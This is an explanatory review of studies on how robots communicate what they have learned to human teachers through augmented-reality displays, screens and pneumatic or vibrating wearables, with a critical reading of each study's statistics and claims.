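A teacher can learn from the three air-filled rings that the tool's height needs attention, but not where the robot plans to put the tool. In their survey, Habibian and colleagues argue that the explanation of a robot's learning and the device that conveys it should be designed together. Researchers who try to explain what a robot has learned rarely think about the device and mostly use a computer screen, while those who build interfaces know which signals people can interpret but seldom have a learning robot in mind. A designer might start with the available device and then look for a summary of the robot's learning that suits it.

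### Pictures for places, touch for alerts

A robot's planned path is detailed, changes continuously and is tied to specific locations, so it suits a visual display. Augmented reality can draw the path where the robot will move by overlaying computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. A warning that the robot is unsure is occasional and can be a simple yes or no, so it suits touch or sound, which also reach people who are looking elsewhere.

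The survey also includes reasons for caution. Diehl and colleagues found that people preferred augmented reality to a screen but made as many mistakes with it when trying to spot faulty robot motions. Diethelm and colleagues found that badly combined signals can confuse people and lower their trust.

The survey's account of the wrapped display doesn't match the teaching experiments. Habibian and colleagues write that when the robot was unsure how to move a particular joint, it inflated the display at that joint. But even in the Local layout, each place along the arm stood for a feature of the task, such as the tool's height, so a firm pouch at the base did not mean the robot was unsure how to move the base joint. Marking joints might be easier for a new teacher to understand, but neither experiment tested this.

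### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

Habibian and colleagues end the survey with an experiment in which the robot learned while people taught it, unlike in the wrapped-display studies. Twelve people, eight of whom had interacted with a robot before, taught a Franka arm to pick up wooden chair legs and insert them into a base. The researchers had already trained the robot, but on too few expert examples to cover the whole task.

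The robot moved by itself while the participant watched. If it headed for the wrong place, the participant could stop it and guide it by hand to the correct waypoint, a position for the arm to reach. The robot then added the correction to its data, retrained its policies and updated its feedback. It started from the same incomplete training for each type of feedback.

As in the earlier work, the researchers measured uncertainty by how much several policies disagreed. The average of the policies' actions gave the next waypoint, and the robot counted as unsure when their standard deviation exceeded 0.45. The researchers give neither a unit nor a reason for this threshold. The actions were joint positions, so if the unit is radians, 0.45 is about 26 degrees, which would be a lot of disagreement to allow for an arm that has to fit a leg into a chair.

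Participants taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they could judge what it had learned only from its behaviour. In another, a monitor beside the arm showed a moving model of the robot, with a green sphere at each waypoint it was confident about and a red one where it was unsure. In the third, participants saw the waypoints through a first-generation Microsoft HoloLens headset and wore a wristband made of inflatable pouches. The wristband stayed slack at 0 psi and inflated to 3 psi when the robot approached a waypoint it was unsure about, so wearers only had to notice a squeeze, not judge levels of pressure.

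| Measure | Screen against behaviour alone | Headset and wristband against behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's error | Lower (p < .05) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Rated learning | Higher (p < .05) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Higher (p < .05) | No clear difference |
| Intuitive | Higher (p < .01) | Higher (p < .01) |
| Easy to interpret | Higher (p < .01) | Higher (p < .01) |
| Preference | Higher (p < .05) | Higher (p < .05) |

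When people saw only the robot's behaviour, they misread which leg was its target 35% of the time. One participant tried to correct a robot that was reaching for the left-most leg by moving it to the right-most one. With the screen or the headset, nobody made this mistake. This is good evidence for showing people the robot's plan, but both interfaces displayed the waypoint, so participants could see which leg came next. No condition showed the waypoints without the uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing where the robot was unsure also helped.

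The robot's error was the distance between where its gripper went and where the chair parts were. It was lowest with the headset and wristband, and significantly lower than with the screen (p < .001). The screen gave people the same information, so the way they received it seems to matter. The markers in the real workspace also showed depth, which likely helped.

Even so, people rated the screen highest for preference, though Habibian and colleagues report no significant difference between the two interfaces. Several people said the headset was heavy and uncomfortable, but one complained that the screen made them look away from the robot.

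The evidence that trust improved is weak. Recalculating the overall p-value from the printed F of 3.55 gives .046, just below the significance threshold, and in the direct comparisons only the screen raised trust significantly. There is no evidence of a benefit for adaptation. Two survey questions asked whether people had adjusted how they worked with the robot, but the answers were too inconsistent to form a reliable scale (Cronbach's alpha was .64, and the researchers required .7), and the ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .70).

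In the abstract of *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Habibian lists "improved teaching, trust, and co-adaptation" as measured benefits of communicating what the robot has learned. The experiment supports the claim about teaching. Trust rose, but the increase was not significant for the combination of augmented reality and touch that the abstract describes. The list should not include co-adaptation, in which the person and robot adjust to each other.

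### What the wristband added

The experiment can't show what touch contributed, because no condition separated the wristband from the headset. The robot's lower error might come entirely from people seeing the waypoints in place. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test the headset alone or pair the wristband with the screen.

The wristband also requires people to wear a device again, which the wrapped display was meant to avoid. In the chair experiment, the headset's markers could show the location, which a squeeze at the wrist doesn't convey. Participants now mostly watched the robot and touched it only to correct it, so pouches on its arm would have been out of reach when an alert was needed, while a wristband stays in contact with the person.

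Losey's laboratory had already tested the two devices separately, in a study without Habibian. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) had ten people steer a robot arm with a joystick while playing a game on a screen at right angles to the arm. The robot had a short list of possible goals, such as spots on two shelves, and inferred from the steering which one the person wanted. A headset displayed paths to the likely goals. When the robot needed help, a wristband squeezed and vibrated in a pattern that prompted the wearer to steer in a certain direction, such as up or down.

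The timing of these alerts depended on how much a wrong guess would cost:

C(s) = Σ b(g) × [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)], over all possible goals g

Here b(g) is the probability the robot assigns to goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, and a_r is the action the robot would take on its own. Q_g scores an action by the negative squared distance left to the goal afterwards, so closer is better. The wristband gave an alert when C exceeded a set threshold.

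Suppose two goals are equally likely, one unit above and one unit below the arm's line of travel, and the arm moves one unit per step. The robot compromises by going straight ahead. When the goals are ten units ahead, this step leaves a squared distance of 82 to either goal, while heading directly for one would leave 81.90 to that goal, so C is 0.10. When the goals are one unit ahead, the figures are 1 and 0.17, and C is 0.83. The robot is just as unsure which goal is right, but compromising now adds about eight times as much squared distance.

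People spent less time steering and taught more efficiently with the headset and wristband together than with the screen or either device alone (p < .01). These two results overlap because the efficiency score is the robot's final confidence in the right goal divided by the steering time. The headset alone did not clearly shorten steering compared with the screen (p = .55). The wristband, with or without the headset, raised people's scores in the game, presumably because they could ignore the robot until the wristband alerted them. Participants in the chair experiment had no second task, so they had less use for an alert.

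Some of Mullen and colleagues' participants also found the headset uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that pairing the wristband with a screen might work about as well as pairing it with a headset. Neither study tried the wristband with a screen, but it is the obvious combination to test given the preference for the screen in the chair experiment.

### Choosing signals for each person

In 2025, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, without Habibian, presented a modular display that addresses a different problem, which is that a signal one person reads easily may confuse another. Wearers put soft rings on their fingers. A ring can convey a message by squeezing at one of four pressures, pulsing at one of two speeds (4 or 7 times a second), or filling one, two or three of its pouches to change the area of contact.

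Circuits of soft silicone valves control the air. Each valve snaps from one state to the other at about 1.7 psi. One circuit turns three on-off inputs into eight outputs, enough for seven signals and "off". Other valves determine how each signal feels. A single valve gives steady pressure, valves linked in a loop make the ring pulse, and valves in a chain fill the pouches one after another, about a quarter of a second apart. The user can change the type of signal by replugging a few tubes, without changing the software.

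An algorithm recommends which signals to use. It looks for the set that transfers the most information between the message θ and the signal s:

I(θ; s) = H(s) − H(s | θ)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term grows with the number of different signals available, and the second grows when the person is unsure which signal goes with which message. The study used the signals in pairs, one on each of two rings. Pressure and contact area give 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, which carry at most log₂ 12 = 3.6 bits of information, and less if the person confuses any of them. Pressure and pulsing give eight combinations (at most 3 bits), and contact area and pulsing give six (at most 2.6 bits).

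To estimate the confusion, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues had people try the signals and set sliders to show how much they liked each type. The algorithm assumes that the more people like a signal, the more accurately they read it. This method takes much less time than measuring each person's just noticeable difference, but someone can like a signal and still misread it.

Thirteen people at Purdue tested the display while guiding a Franka arm by hand. In one task, two signals gave the position of a hidden target on a four-by-four grid. In the other, the first signal indicated one of seven ingredients and the second indicated one of three plates. Each person completed eight trials per task with each of the three pairs of signals.

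In the grid task, people made smaller errors with the pair the algorithm recommended than with its second choice (p < .05) or its third (p < .001). In the ingredient task, the recommended pair clearly beat only the third choice (p < .05). The paper's text gives p = .10 for the comparison with the second choice and a figure caption gives .197, neither of which is significant. Completion times did not clearly differ. People also rated the recommended pair higher for trust, clarity and preference.

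These p-values are probably too small. With 13 people and three pairs, the second number in the brackets after F should be at most 24, but the paper reports values up to 206. A study with 104 people would give 206, and 13 people times eight trials is 104, so the analysis seems to treat each person's eight trials as if they came from eight different people.

It is also unclear how much the personal recommendation mattered. The algorithm chose pressure and contact area for nine of the 13 people, so only the other four provide evidence against giving everyone that pair. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues report that every participant performed best with their own recommended pair, but pressure and contact area also had the most levels. Two pulsing speeds cannot distinguish four grid positions, so some of the errors with the other pairs may have come from missing levels rather than misread signals.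 As in the welding experiment, the signals did not convey anything the robot had learned, since people were using them to find a target the robot already had.

### Evidence from other groups

The chair experiment did not compare vision, touch and the two combined. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) made that comparison for a related problem in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*. Their 15 participants demonstrated tasks with a hand-held gripper, without touching the robot. People can easily move such a gripper too fast or too far for a robot to follow, so participants received feedback on whether the robot could reproduce their motion.

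To calculate feasibility, one learned model predicts the command that would produce the motion, and another predicts where that command would take the robot. The further the prediction is from the demonstration, the less feasible the motion. All 15 participants first gave demonstrations without feedback. Then five saw their path, coloured by feasibility, on a screen after each demonstration, five felt the handle vibrate during the motion when feasibility was low, and five had both. Afterwards, the researchers trained policies on the demonstrations and ran them on a real robot.

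| Feedback during teaching | Robot's success: inserting a peg | Robot's success: tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and touch | 90% | 88% |
| Vision only | 78% | 60% |
| Touch only | 66% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 26.7% |

Vision worked better than touch in the peg task, where position mattered most, and touch worked better in the circle task, where people tended to move too fast. This broadly fits the roles of the two senses described in the survey. However, people saw the picture after the motion and felt the vibration during it, so timing may explain the difference as much as the sense used. Combining the two worked best in both tasks, although its lead over touch alone in the circle task was not significant.

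Each group had five people, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The bottom row also exaggerates the benefit of feedback, because those policies came from a simpler training method. People who used touch alone for the circle reported more effort and frustration.

In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) tested wristbands on people who controlled simulated robot arms by moving their hands. They cite the wrapped and modular displays as earlier uses of touch to convey a message instead of imitating a physical sensation. Their wristbands signalled that the robot had a secure grip, or that it was about to crush or drop something. In a first study, 12 people compared air pressure and vibration for these messages. The participants preferred a steady squeeze for a secure grip and vibration for a warning.

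A second study, with 12 new people, compared these wristbands with coloured graphics on the gripper, air pressure on the fingertips that rose with the gripper's force, and no feedback. Participants used one hand to move fragile cubes. They ranked the fingertip display slightly ahead of the wristbands, but the difference was not significant, and no type of feedback changed how many cubes they moved. One person said, "I was thinking about my wrist more than my fingers". The wrapped-display papers had suggested that worn devices might require this kind of extra mental effort.

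The order reversed when 20 people used both hands, holding a slippery container with one gripper while filling it with the other. They ranked the wristbands first and rated their awareness of the robot and objects higher with them than with fingertip pressure (p = .031). With the wristbands, they broke an average of 7.4 cubes, compared with 10.7 without feedback, and dropped an average of 3.35 containers, compared with 5.8 with fingertip pressure. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ratings support the paper's title better than the performance results do. Twelve of the 20 had taken part in the first study, so they already had practice with the wristbands.

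An alert can also disturb the hand that feels it, or even the other hand. A participant told Huang and colleagues, "sometimes I break the cube because the cup starts vibrating." Similarly, a sudden squeeze at the wrist could make someone guiding a robot arm jerk it, and the robot would record the jerk as part of the demonstration.
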